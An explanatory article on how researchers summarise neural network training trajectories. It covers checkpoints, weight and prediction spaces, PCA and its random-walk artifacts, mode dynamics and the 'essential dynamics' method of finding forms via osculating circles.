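# Low-dimensional and latent-state models of neural network training trajectories

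## Training as a path: checkpoints, spaces and principal components

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers over thousands or millions of small steps, and each step produces a new version of the network. A training trajectory is the sequence of these versions, viewed as a path through some space. Because each version can have billions of weights, too many to inspect one by one, researchers summarize the path as a curve in two or three dimensions, a sequence of a few labels, or a simple rule of motion. They use these summaries to study whether learning proceeds in stages and why two runs of the same training program sometimes turn out differently.

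### Weights, loss and checkpoints

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, a single number that falls as the network's outputs get closer to the right answers. For example, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and each step moves the weights a short way downhill:

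$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Most training programs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step, so the path is noisy as it descends.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one step, and a run is one complete training of one network. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. Each run in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed sets both the starting weights and the contents of the batches.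 The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so different seeds produce different sequences, not just the same ones in another order.

Checkpoints are usually denser early in training, when models change fastest. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used checkpoints from steps 100, 350 and 1,250, then at widening intervals up to step 30,800. Many studies use only some of the available checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, used 27 of Pythia's 154. The spacing affects most summaries of a trajectory, because they weight every checkpoint equally, however many steps separate it from the next.

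### Weights, outputs or metrics

Before anyone can draw a path, they have to decide what the coordinates are. There are three common choices.

The most direct space is weight space, which has one axis per weight, so a point in it determines the model completely. But networks of different sizes or designs have different axes, so their paths have no common space. Even two runs of the same design are hard to compare, because swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, changes the network's point in weight space but not the function it computes. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, had to draw the weight paths of five Pythia sizes separately, and the paths' relative positions and directions had no meaning. Weight distances are still useful within a single run. In the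 one-billion-weight Pythia model, the checkpoint at step 116,000 lay abnormally far from the checkpoints on either side, and Kishino and colleagues discarded it as a probable faulty save.

The second choice is to ignore the weights and record what the model does. The researcher runs every checkpoint on a fixed set of probe inputs and joins each checkpoint's outputs into one long vector. When the outputs are probabilities, this vector is a point in prediction space. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) did this for image classifiers in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. With *N* images and *C* classes, the space has *N*(*C* − 1) dimensions, since the probabilities for each image must add up to 1. For 50,000 images in ten classes, that is 450,000 dimensions. The space is still enormous, but any network that classifies the same images can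 be placed in it, whatever its architecture. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) similarly placed 1,018 language models on one map, using the log-probability that each model gave to each text in a fixed collection.

A shared space allows measurements that are impossible in weight space. Kishino and colleagues used 10,000 texts to measure differences between Pythia models by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At the end of training, 410-million-weight models from different seeds differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, and models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7. These figures depend on the probe texts. A fresh sample from the same corpus gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.99 for one model's checkpoints), but Kishino and colleagues did not test other kinds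 of text, and two models that agree on every probe text can still disagree on other inputs.

Whether a model seems to have settled down can depend on the space in which its checkpoints are compared. Kishino and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints between steps 120,000 and 130,000 to measure how the squared distance from a starting checkpoint grows with the number of steps. It grew roughly as the number of steps to the power *c*, where *c* was close to 1 in weight space, as for a particle drifting at random, and about 0.2 for the log-probabilities. Over ten times as many steps, the squared distance therefore grows about tenfold in the weights but only about 1.6-fold in the log-probabilities. The weights can keep moving while the outputs barely change because many different settings of the weights give nearly the same behavior.

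The third choice reduces each checkpoint to a handful of metrics. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses 14, all functions of the weights, such as their mean, variance and L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The number of parameters in the paper's statistical model grows with the square of the number of coordinates, which rules out using raw weights. Every network has a mean and a norm, so metrics can be compared across seeds and, with suitable rescaling, across sizes. However, very different networks can have the same norm, and a change that affects none of the chosen metrics does not appear in the path.

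### Principal component analysis

Weight space and prediction space both have too many dimensions to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which a set of points varies most. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction of greatest spread, PC2 is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to PC1, and so on.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, describe the procedure for training paths. They fixed 512 probe sequences, on each of which the model makes 16 numerical predictions, so every checkpoint became a row of 8,192 numbers. They stacked the rows into a matrix and subtracted from each column its own average, a step known as centering. They then computed the singular value decomposition of the centered matrix $F$:

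$$F = U \Lambda V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components, in order of importance. The singular values, on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, measure the spread along each component. Multiplying $F$ by the first two columns of $V$ gives each checkpoint two coordinates, called its scores. Joining the checkpoints in training order gives a curve. The explained variance of a component is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

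The curve can show the order in which a network learns its inputs. Suppose a network has one output for each of two probe inputs, where 0 means it has not learned the input and 1 means it has. If the outputs at three successive checkpoints are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the network learned the first input before the second. The average of the three points is (2/3, 1/3).

| Checkpoint | Outputs | After centering | PC1 score | PC2 score |
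|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (−2/3, −1/3) | −0.71 | −0.24 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1/3, −1/3) | 0 | 0.47 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1/3, 2/3) | 0.71 | −0.24 |

PC1 points along (1, 1) and PC2 along (1, −1), each scaled to length 1. The squared scores add up to 1 on PC1 and 1/3 on PC2, so PC1 explains 75% of the variance and PC2 explains 25%. The PC1 score tracks the sum of the two outputs, or how much the network has learned overall, and rises throughout. The PC2 score tracks the difference between the outputs, rising while the first input is ahead and falling once the second has caught up. Plotting the two scores against each other gives an arch.

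The arch comes entirely from the order of learning. Had the network learned both inputs at the same pace, through (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1), the path would have been a straight line, with PC1 explaining everything. Had it learned the second input first, the arch would have bent the other way. (The sign of a component is arbitrary, so up and down mean something only when two runs share the same axes.)

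In a real run, each component is a weighted mixture of thousands of outputs. A turn in PC2 means that one group of outputs changed before another, but it takes separate tests to find out which group changed first and whether the difference amounts to a new ability. The turn itself may be an artifact, since a purely random walk in many dimensions also produces smooth arches under PCA.

The percentages depend on choices unrelated to the network, such as which checkpoints are saved and whether they are centered. If the experimenter had saved one more checkpoint at (0, 0), before any learning, PC1's share would have risen from 75% to 79%, and its direction would have tilted toward the first input. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) does not center the weights when analyzing their cumulative drift over 51 checkpoints, on the grounds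 that centering removes the steady part of the drift and spreads it over all the components. That seems too strong as a general statement, because PC1 still captures the steady progress after centering in the three-point example. Without centering, though, the leading direction in that example would account for 87% of the total squared distance from the origin, so explained variances with and without centering are not comparable.

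t-SNE, another popular way to reduce a path to a few dimensions, is designed to keep neighboring points together, even if this distorts large-scale distances. When Kishino and colleagues applied it in three dimensions to the later training of a Pythia model, the path appeared to spiral. The spiral's period grew as they enlarged t-SNE's neighborhood, and they concluded that the spiral was mainly an artifact. PCA has no neighborhood setting, and it tends to bring out what several runs have in common. In a joint PCA of all five Pythia sizes, the leading components rose and fell almost together, and the differences between sizes appeared in the lower components.

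### Transformers and the events in their training

Much of the work on training paths concerns transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. Components called attention heads let each position draw information from other positions, though in language models only from earlier ones.

During training, transformers acquire in-context learning, the ability to make better predictions by using material earlier in the input, with no change to the model's weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. They also made early use of PCA on training paths, applying it to the losses of many checkpoints on 10,000 fixed tokens.

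An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in the same early phase of training in which in-context learning improves sharply, and proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) concludes instead that in-context learning depends chiefly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds a role for both. Disabling function-vector heads did more damage when the model had to learn a task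 from a few examples, while the damage from disabling induction heads grew with position in a long text.

Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training data early but succeeds on unseen data only much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on those equations was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Several explanations of grokking give a central role to weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows that the delay can occur without it. Power and colleagues also used no weight decay in the run described here.

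The local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates a model's effective complexity, as distinct from its number of weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it by volume. The definition uses the set of weight settings near a minimum of the loss whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε to the power of the LLC. The LLC is 1 for the bowl-shaped loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ and 1/4 for $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is much flatter around zero. A low value means that many nearby settings do almost equally well, so specifying the solution takes little precision.

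Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues' estimator makes random changes to the weights while holding them near the checkpoint and favoring low loss, averages how much the loss rises, and multiplies that average by *n*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. The random sampling needs careful tuning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 in five experiments to keep it numerically stable. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* that the definition applies at a minimum of the loss, and that a checkpoint from the middle of training may not be at one.

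### Pictures, labels and rules

The methods also differ in what they produce. A projection such as PCA gives each checkpoint its own position in a continuous space, and the reader must decide where one stage ends and another begins. The number of dimensions can be very small. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reduces each step to one number and reports that this is enough to detect the onset of chaos, where tiny differences between two runs grow exponentially.

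A latent-state model gives each checkpoint a label instead of a position. Each label stands for one of a few unobserved conditions that are assumed to produce the measurements. Hu and colleagues used a hidden Markov model for this. For the three checkpoints above, the labels might be "nothing learned", "first input learned" and "both learned". Labels make it easy to compare the routes of many runs, but the model divides a path into states whether the path is smooth or has real breaks.

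A dynamical model is a rule for the next step. One rule that fits the example sets the first output to 1 and the second output to the first output's previous value. It takes (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), where it stays. Unlike a picture or a set of labels, the rule predicts checkpoints that have not been saved yet. However, many other rules fit the two transitions equally well, so two transitions are far too few to determine the rule.

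In special cases researchers can derive the rule instead of fitting it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer with 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the length of the vectors that represent its data (114,688 weights for *D* = 64). They proved that its path never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace if the weights start at zero, every step uses the exact average gradient over all possible data, and rotating the data leaves its statistics unchanged. Weights with a certain simple structure always have a gradient with the same structure, so every step preserves it. In their experiments only three of the 19 dimensions mattered for the induction head, and a network confined to those three learned in nearly the same way, but slightly faster. For training within those three dimensions, they proved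 that the three parameters always emerge in the same order and that the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

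## Principal components of the weights, and the paths that chance produces

For most training runs, no one has proved that the weights stay in a small subspace, so researchers usually look for such a subspace in the saved weights. They apply PCA to the weights as they do to outputs, so each component is a direction in weight space, with one entry per weight. A large network has millions of weights, but PCA on *n* checkpoints gives at most *n* − 1 components, and the scores depend only on the distances between checkpoints.

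The practice of plotting training paths in the plane of their leading principal components dates from about 2016. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, credit it to Eliana Lorch and Zachary Lipton, who each made such plots. Hao Li and colleagues later added contours of the loss over the same plane. The paths looked smooth in these plots, although they looked like random wandering when projected onto randomly chosen directions, and the first few components held 80–90% of the variance. The natural interpretation was that training is noisy but moves mainly, and consistently, in a handful of directions. However, the 2016 paper on visualizing training trajectories also contained oscillations and looping curves that its author found hard to explain, as hardmath123 recounts in *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*.

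### A random walk in many dimensions

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied the same procedure to a path on which nothing is learned. A random walk starts at zero and adds an independent random step each time:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

The steps $\xi_t$ average zero, so the walk has no preferred direction. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, they found that component *k* explains this share of the variance:

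$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The score on component *k* follows a cosine that completes *k* half-periods between the first step and the last.

| Component | Share of variance | Running total | Score over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% | crosses once from one side to the other |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% | goes across and comes back |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% | crosses three times |
| 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% | crosses four times |

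The first 12 components of a random walk explain 95% of its variance, and the first 66 explain 99%. A random walk therefore reproduces the 80–90% that researchers had found in the first few components of real training runs.

It also reproduces the smooth curves. Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions oscillate at different fixed rates. PC2 against PC1 is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and PC3 against PC1 is an S-shaped cubic. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the scores differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. In a second simulation, with 1,000 dimensions and noise that was stronger in some directions than in others, the curves were rougher but had the same shapes.

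The smoothness needs many dimensions. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots walks of increasing dimension on their first two components. The five-dimensional walk still looks random, the 25-dimensional one starts to look suspiciously orderly, and the 500-dimensional one sweeps from left to right as if it knew where it was going. The high share of PC1 is less dependent on dimension. One commenter on the post observes that it tends to be at least 61% however many dimensions and steps there are. (In one dimension it is 100%, since there is only one component.)

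Without centering, the baseline is higher still. For a random walk measured from its starting point, the *k*th direction accounts for a share of 8/(π²(2*k* − 1)²), which is 81% for the first direction and 9% for the second. These figures are the correct baseline for an uncentered analysis of cumulative drift in the weights.

### Why a running total produces cosines

In a space with very many dimensions, two independent random steps are almost always nearly at right angles, and steps drawn from the same distribution have nearly the same length. If that length is 1, the points at steps *s* and *t* are about √|*s* − *t*| apart, by Pythagoras' theorem. All long random walks in such a space therefore have almost the same table of distances between their points, and because PCA scores depend only on that table, their PCA plots look almost the same.

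The picture itself comes from a short calculation. Let *G* be the *n* × *n* matrix of dot products between the centered positions. Its eigenvectors, suitably scaled, are the PCA scores, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Taking differences between neighboring positions recovers the steps, which are orthogonal and of length 1. It follows that, for sequences that average zero, the inverse of *G* is the matrix *L* that turns a sequence *c* into

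$$(Lc)_t = 2c_t - c_{t-1} - c_{t+1}$$

with $c_1 - c_2$ and $c_n - c_{n-1}$ at the two ends. Applying *L* to the cosine $c_t = \cos(\pi k (t - \tfrac{1}{2})/n)$ gives back the same cosine multiplied by $2[1 - \cos(\pi k/n)]$. The eigenvalues of *G* are the reciprocals of these factors:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\,[1 - \cos(\pi k/n)]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The eigenvalues add up to about *n*²/6, so the *k*th component's share of the variance is about 6/(π²*k*²). Random steps contain fast and slow variation in equal amounts. Adding up the steps largely cancels the fast variation but lets the slow variation accumulate, so the slowest cosine dominates.

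Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived the same eigenvalues differently, by approximating the matrices with circulant ones, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, called the rigor of the analysis "extremely precarious" and trusted its conclusions only qualitatively. That objection applies more to the derivation than to the result, because the cosines and eigenvalues above are exact for any number of points when the steps are exactly orthogonal and equal in length.

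The formulas are exact even for three points. Setting *n* = 3 gives eigenvalues of 1 and 1/3, which are the sums of squared scores in the earlier example of a network that learned one probe input and then another. The calculation assumes only that the steps are equal in length and at right angles, as the two steps in that example were. A network that learned a thousand inputs one at a time, at a steady pace, would therefore produce the same cosines as a random walk, with 61% of the variance on PC1. The cosines are evidence that successive changes point in unrelated directions, but they don't distinguish noise from learning.

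### Drift, momentum and a bowl

Real training has a direction, so a plain random walk is only a starting point for modeling it. If every step also includes a small constant drift, PC1 eventually aligns with the drift, and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without it. A PC1 share of variance well above the plain walk's 61% is therefore a sign of drift.

Many training programs use momentum, in which each step keeps a fraction γ of the previous one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the scores are still cosines with momentum and that, for a very long walk, each component's share of the variance is unchanged. Over a shorter walk, momentum increases the leading components' share.

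They also studied a walk in a quadratic bowl, a rough model of noisy training near a minimum of the loss. Each step first pulls the point back toward the bottom by a fraction α of its distance:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

If the point starts at the minimum, the pull is weak at first and the path looks like a free random walk. After about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, the pull balances the spread from the noise. With α = 0.001 and steps of typical length 1, this happens after about 500 steps, at a distance of about 22 from the minimum. The point then wanders over a sphere of that radius. Each coordinate keeps crossing zero, but in thousands of dimensions the coordinates practically never all come near zero together, so the point does not return to the minimum.

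Whether the bowl is visible in a PCA plot depends on how many steps are recorded. In 1,000-step simulations, a walk with α = 0.0001 was almost identical to a free walk, one with α = 0.001 had visibly begun to deviate, and at α = 0.1 the Lissajous curves were unrecognizable. A real loss surface is steeper in some directions than in others. The walk settles quickly in the steep directions and keeps spreading in the flat ones, where movement changes the loss least. The flat directions therefore come to dominate the plot, even if there are relatively few of them.

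### Comparison with three trained models

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared these walks with real training. Their simplest model was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, trained for 10,000 steps to an accuracy of 29.1%. The largest was ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, trained for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet to an accuracy of 71.46%. They saved the weights at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training, and at every hundredth step throughout. ResNet's weight vectors were too long for direct PCA, so Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compressed each to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves distances.

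At the start of training, the linear model's path was more directed than a random walk. By the middle, the variance had spread out over the components other than PC1, as it does for a random walk that has settled in a bowl-shaped potential. ResNet's components matched the variance shares of a random walk except for PC1, which held far more than the expected 61%, especially at the end of training. ResNet's path on the first two components was a parabola with its ends turned slightly outward, which is consistent with a random walk with strong drift.

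The paper also includes a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The training paths of all three models resembled a random walk with drift. Over the whole of training, though, the paths looked more like a walk whose steps shrink exponentially. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also ran a linear regression on artificial data, and its steps did shrink that way.

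ResNet's training was not a random walk, since a random walk in 25 million dimensions would not have produced a network that could classify photographs. But apart from the excess on PC1, a plot of ResNet's leading components looks much the same as one made from noise, so the smooth curves in it are poor evidence about learning.

### Smooth signals and small delays

The same problem occurs in other fields. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein built on work by Moore, Ahmed and Antia, who were studying the evolution of influenza when they showed that random walks can look low-dimensional. In neuroscience, Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that contain no oscillation. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that these components appear if the signals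 are smooth in time or space, or if they are shifted copies of one brief signal. Very different datasets can therefore have similar components, and Dyer and Kording warn that a result from any method of this kind is compatible with many possible realities.

The effect of shifts is easy to derive. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers many neurons that all follow the same curve *z*(*t*), each with its own small delay or advance τ. For small τ,

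$$z(t+\tau) \approx z(t) + \tau z'(t)$$

PCA then tends to find one component shaped like *z* and another shaped like its slope *z*′, with later components resembling higher derivatives. As a result, the plot appears to show several underlying processes when there is only one.

The same arithmetic applies to a network whose outputs all improve along one S-shaped curve at slightly different times. The slope of an S-curve is a hump, so PC2 rises and falls around the moment of fastest improvement. This hump is not evidence of a temporary ability. In the neuroscience case, the neurons came from separate recording sessions, so their delays were partly an accident of measurement. But a checkpoint's outputs all come from the same network at the same step, so their differences in timing are real, though they may only reflect that some examples are a little harder than others.

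### When a bend marks something real

Researchers should therefore expect high explained variance, a smooth arch on PC1 and PC2, and regular waves on later components, even if learning has no structure. None of these is enough to show that training has stages or happens in a few dimensions.

The bends may still be meaningful, as a commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* argues. If a process really does develop in stages, the commenter says, PCA tends to turn PC1 into a "developmental clock". PC2 then reverses near the midpoint of development, which may be far from the midpoint in training steps. The commenter reports seeing this in several systems but had only partly proved it, and advises caution. The example of inputs learned one at a time supports the general idea, because every step in it is a real stage and the curve is still a perfect set of cosines.

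The position of a bend is more informative than its existence. For a walk with equal steps, PC2 reverses halfway through the checkpoints. A reversal after a tenth of them rules out that walk, but not one whose steps shrink, which covers most of its distance early and so reverses early too. Because steps usually shrink during training, a fair comparison uses a random walk with the same step lengths as the run, recorded at the same checkpoints. A bend that still stands out needs support from a measurement that does not use PCA, such as a sudden change in the loss on one kind of input.

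Another commenter on the post suggests a permutation test, in which the researcher shuffles the data to destroy its correlations, repeats the PCA many times and checks whether the real components are unusually strong. Shuffling whole checkpoints changes nothing, because PCA ignores their order. Shuffling each weight's values separately destroys the correlations, but an ordinary random walk would also easily pass this test, because its successive positions are strongly correlated. A more useful comparison is a path made by reversing the sign of each of the run's own steps at random and adding the steps up again. This preserves the step lengths and removes any consistent direction.

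### Low dimension in weights and in predictions

A simple path through weight space might seem to imply a simple path through prediction space, or the reverse. Neither follows.

A network with a single weight *w* that outputs sin(*wx*) for the input *x* has a one-dimensional weight space. As *w* rises evenly from 0 to 2π, the outputs for the probe inputs 1 to 10 trace sine waves of ten different frequencies, uncorrelated with each other and equal in variance. PCA of these outputs finds ten components that each explain 10% of the variance, so no linear subspace with fewer than ten dimensions contains the output path.

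The opposite case comes from swapping units within a layer, which moves a network in weight space without changing its function. If gradient descent trains a network and a copy with swapped units on the same batches, each update to the copy is the original's update with the same units swapped, and the two networks make identical predictions at every checkpoint. Their paths through weight space point in different directions, so a hundred such copies would trace one path in prediction space but up to a hundred in weight space.

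Different random seeds have a similar effect. Their starting weights are independent random vectors, which in a large network are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length. PCA on the starting points of ten runs gives nine components that each explain about 11% of the variance, and every further run adds another component. So even before training begins, the weights of different runs share no small linear subspace, although each run's path may later look low-dimensional by itself. Mao and colleagues found that the predictions of many image classifiers do lie close to a shared low-dimensional surface, and suggested that the optimization problem in deep learning is "inherently low-dimensional". That may be true of the predictions, but the example of the relabeled copies shows that the same claim about the weights needs separate evidence.

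### Connecting directions in weight space to outputs

If weights and predictions can behave so differently, a direction in weight space needs a test of its effect on the outputs. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, provides one. The method starts from the updates between successive checkpoints, $v_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ is all the weights at checkpoint *t*. A singular value decomposition of the updates gives a set of modes $u_k$, each a direction along which many weights move in fixed proportion, and amplitudes $a_{k,t}$, which give the distance moved along each mode at each update:

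$$v_t = \sum_k a_{k,t}\,u_k$$

Analyzing the updates instead of the positions avoids the running total that produced the cosines. For a pure random walk with equal steps in many dimensions, all the modes of the updates would be about equally strong.

Honarvar then estimates each mode's effect on the outputs by multiplying the mode by its amplitude and by the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, evaluated along the path between checkpoints. Adding up these contributions for a few modes reconstructs how the outputs changed. An *R*² of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and a value below 0 means it is worse than predicting the average value everywhere.

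Honarvar tested this on five autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). Each run had 1,960 updates between its 1,961 checkpoints. The 50 modes with the most motion accounted for 43.8% of the squared movement of the weights. If the updates had all been the same size and at right angles to each other, 50 modes would have accounted for about 2.6%. A few updates being much larger than the rest could explain some of the excess. On held-out images, the 50 modes reconstructed the change in the output colors with an *R*² of 0.912.

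The second test used 51 checkpoints of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, spanning its whole training run. It measured the model's outputs as logits, the raw scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities. Honarvar ranked the 50 modes by their effect on the logits for one set of texts and tested them on another. Twenty modes reconstructed the change in the logits with an *R*² of 0.967.

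As a control, Honarvar applied a signed permutation to the modes, shuffling their entries among the weights and flipping some signs. This preserves every mode's length and the angles between modes, but changes which weights move together. The reconstructions failed, with an *R*² of −0.64 for the autoencoders (on training images) and −0.89 for Pythia, even with all 50 of Pythia's modes. The modes' lengths and angles alone therefore cannot explain the result. But the control is a fairly weak test, since scrambling any real update would ruin its effect, and it does not show that the leading modes are better than other directions from the same run.

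In Pythia, the five modes with the largest effect on the outputs gave an *R*² of 0.73, while the five that moved the most gave only 0.13. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can miss the ones that matter most for behavior.

In the other comparison, Honarvar trained small transformers to continue repeated patterns, found their leading modes, and then retrained the models from the same starting weights while blocking all movement along those modes. After 7,000 steps, accuracy on held-out sequences was 95.7% without blocking, 29.8% with one mode blocked and 21.5% with three. Blocking modes with similar amounts of movement but less effect on the outputs left accuracy at 86–89%. This is good evidence that the leading modes matter for learning in that task. However, finding them required a completed run, and a network might learn the task despite the block if it trained for longer than the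 10,000 steps allowed.

The 20-mode Pythia reconstruction never picked the same most likely next token as the real model, despite its *R*² of 0.967. The *R*² averages over all 50,304 logits, while the model's top choice depends only on which logit is largest, so small errors can change it every time. Agreement rose to 64.1% with 101 checkpoints, a more accurate calculation and 80 of the 100 modes, compared with 96.9% when Honarvar used the complete updates. Each run has its own set of modes, and Honarvar did not test whether the same ones recur across runs.

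## Essential dynamics: turning points in the path of a model's outputs

A bend in a PCA plot can easily arise by chance, so Hoogland and colleagues proposed a stricter test for milestones in learning in the first version of their 2024 paper. They looked for moments when a network's outputs turn around a single point in every plane of the leading components at once, and called that point a "form".

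Hoogland and colleagues called the whole method essential dynamics, a term from molecular dynamics, the computer simulation of moving atoms. Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen used it in the title of a 1993 paper on proteins. A protein can have thousands of atoms, each with three coordinates, but many atoms move together, and PCA of their positions over time finds the largest of these shared movements. Hoogland and colleagues similarly applied PCA to a network's outputs during training.

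### From outputs to a curve

Hoogland and colleagues studied two small transformers. One, with about 3 million weights, learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000 weights, learned linear regression in context. Each sequence contained noisy input-output examples of a new linear rule, and the network had to predict the output for the next input.

For each transformer, they stacked every checkpoint's outputs on the same probe inputs into a matrix and applied PCA. The language model's outputs were logits. The paper's formula does not show centering, but it calls the result a covariance matrix, which implies centering. They kept three components, so each checkpoint became a point with its three scores as coordinates.

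Next, they smoothed each score over time with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces every value with a weighted average of its neighbors. For the language model, the kernel's standard deviation grew from 50 at the start to 160 by step 30,000. Smoothing matters because the method depends on how sharply the path bends, and measuring this involves second derivatives, which greatly amplify noise. Finally, they plotted the smoothed path in the PC1–PC2, PC1–PC3 and PC2–PC3 planes and studied its shape in each.

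### Osculating circles, vertices and cusps

The osculating circle at a point on a curve is the circle that best fits the curve there. It passes through the point in the same direction as the curve and bends equally sharply, so it is smaller where the curve bends more tightly.

Hoogland and colleagues use the parabola (*t*, 1 − *t*²) as an example. At its top, where *t* = 0, the osculating circle has radius 1/2 and center (0, 1/2). The squared distance from that center to the curve is

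$$t^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + t^4$$

The *t*² terms cancel, so the curve stays very close to the circle. At *t* = 0.1, the squared distance has changed by only 0.0001.

A curve has contact of order 4 or more with a circle if the first three derivatives of this squared distance are zero at the point where they touch. An osculating circle normally has contact of order 3, with only the first two derivatives zero. A vertex is a point where the osculating circle has contact of order 4 or more. At most vertices, the curvature has a local maximum or minimum, as it does at the top of the parabola.

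The evolute is the path the center of the osculating circle follows as the point moves along the curve. For the parabola, the center is at (−4*t*³, 1/2 − 3*t*²). As *t* increases through zero, the center rises to (0, 1/2), stops and goes back down, so the evolute has a sharp tip that points at the vertex. Near the vertex, osculating circles from neighboring points almost coincide, so they stand out when many are drawn together. Hoogland and colleagues used both the sharp tips and the nearly coinciding circles to find vertices in their plots.

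A cusp is a sharp point on the curve itself. Hoogland and colleagues define it as a point where the curve's first and second derivatives are both zero, though in practice they looked for abrupt changes of direction. They treat a cusp as a vertex whose circle has shrunk to radius zero, so the circle's center is on the curve. Requiring the second derivative to be zero is stricter than requiring order-4 contact, which only needs the first three derivatives of the squared distance from the center to be zero. The standard cusp (*t*², *t*³) has order-4 contact at its tip, where the squared distance is *t*⁴ + *t*⁶, but it doesn't meet their definition because its second derivative there is nonzero.

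### What counts as a form

A form consists of a time $t_0$ and a point $Q = (q_1, q_2, q_3)$ in the space of the three components. At $t_0$, the path must have a vertex or a cusp in each of the three planes. The projection of $Q$ onto each plane must be the center of the osculating circle if the path has a vertex there, or the location of the cusp if it has a cusp.

Hoogland and colleagues prove that the path then has order-4 contact with a sphere around *Q*. Write $d_{12}$, $d_{13}$ and $d_{23}$ for the distances between the path γ and *Q* as measured in the three planes. Every coordinate appears in two planes, so

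$$\|\gamma - Q\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{12}^2 + d_{13}^2 + d_{23}^2\right)$$

If the first three derivatives of each term on the right are zero, so are those of the left side.

The point *Q* corresponds to a list of outputs for the probe inputs, so researchers can examine which outputs are unusually high or low, although no checkpoint has to produce them. The language model's first form has coordinates (99, −5, 14), which puts 98% of its squared length on PC1, so interpreting it is almost the same as interpreting PC1. In the second form, at (−21, 33, 30), all three components contribute substantially.

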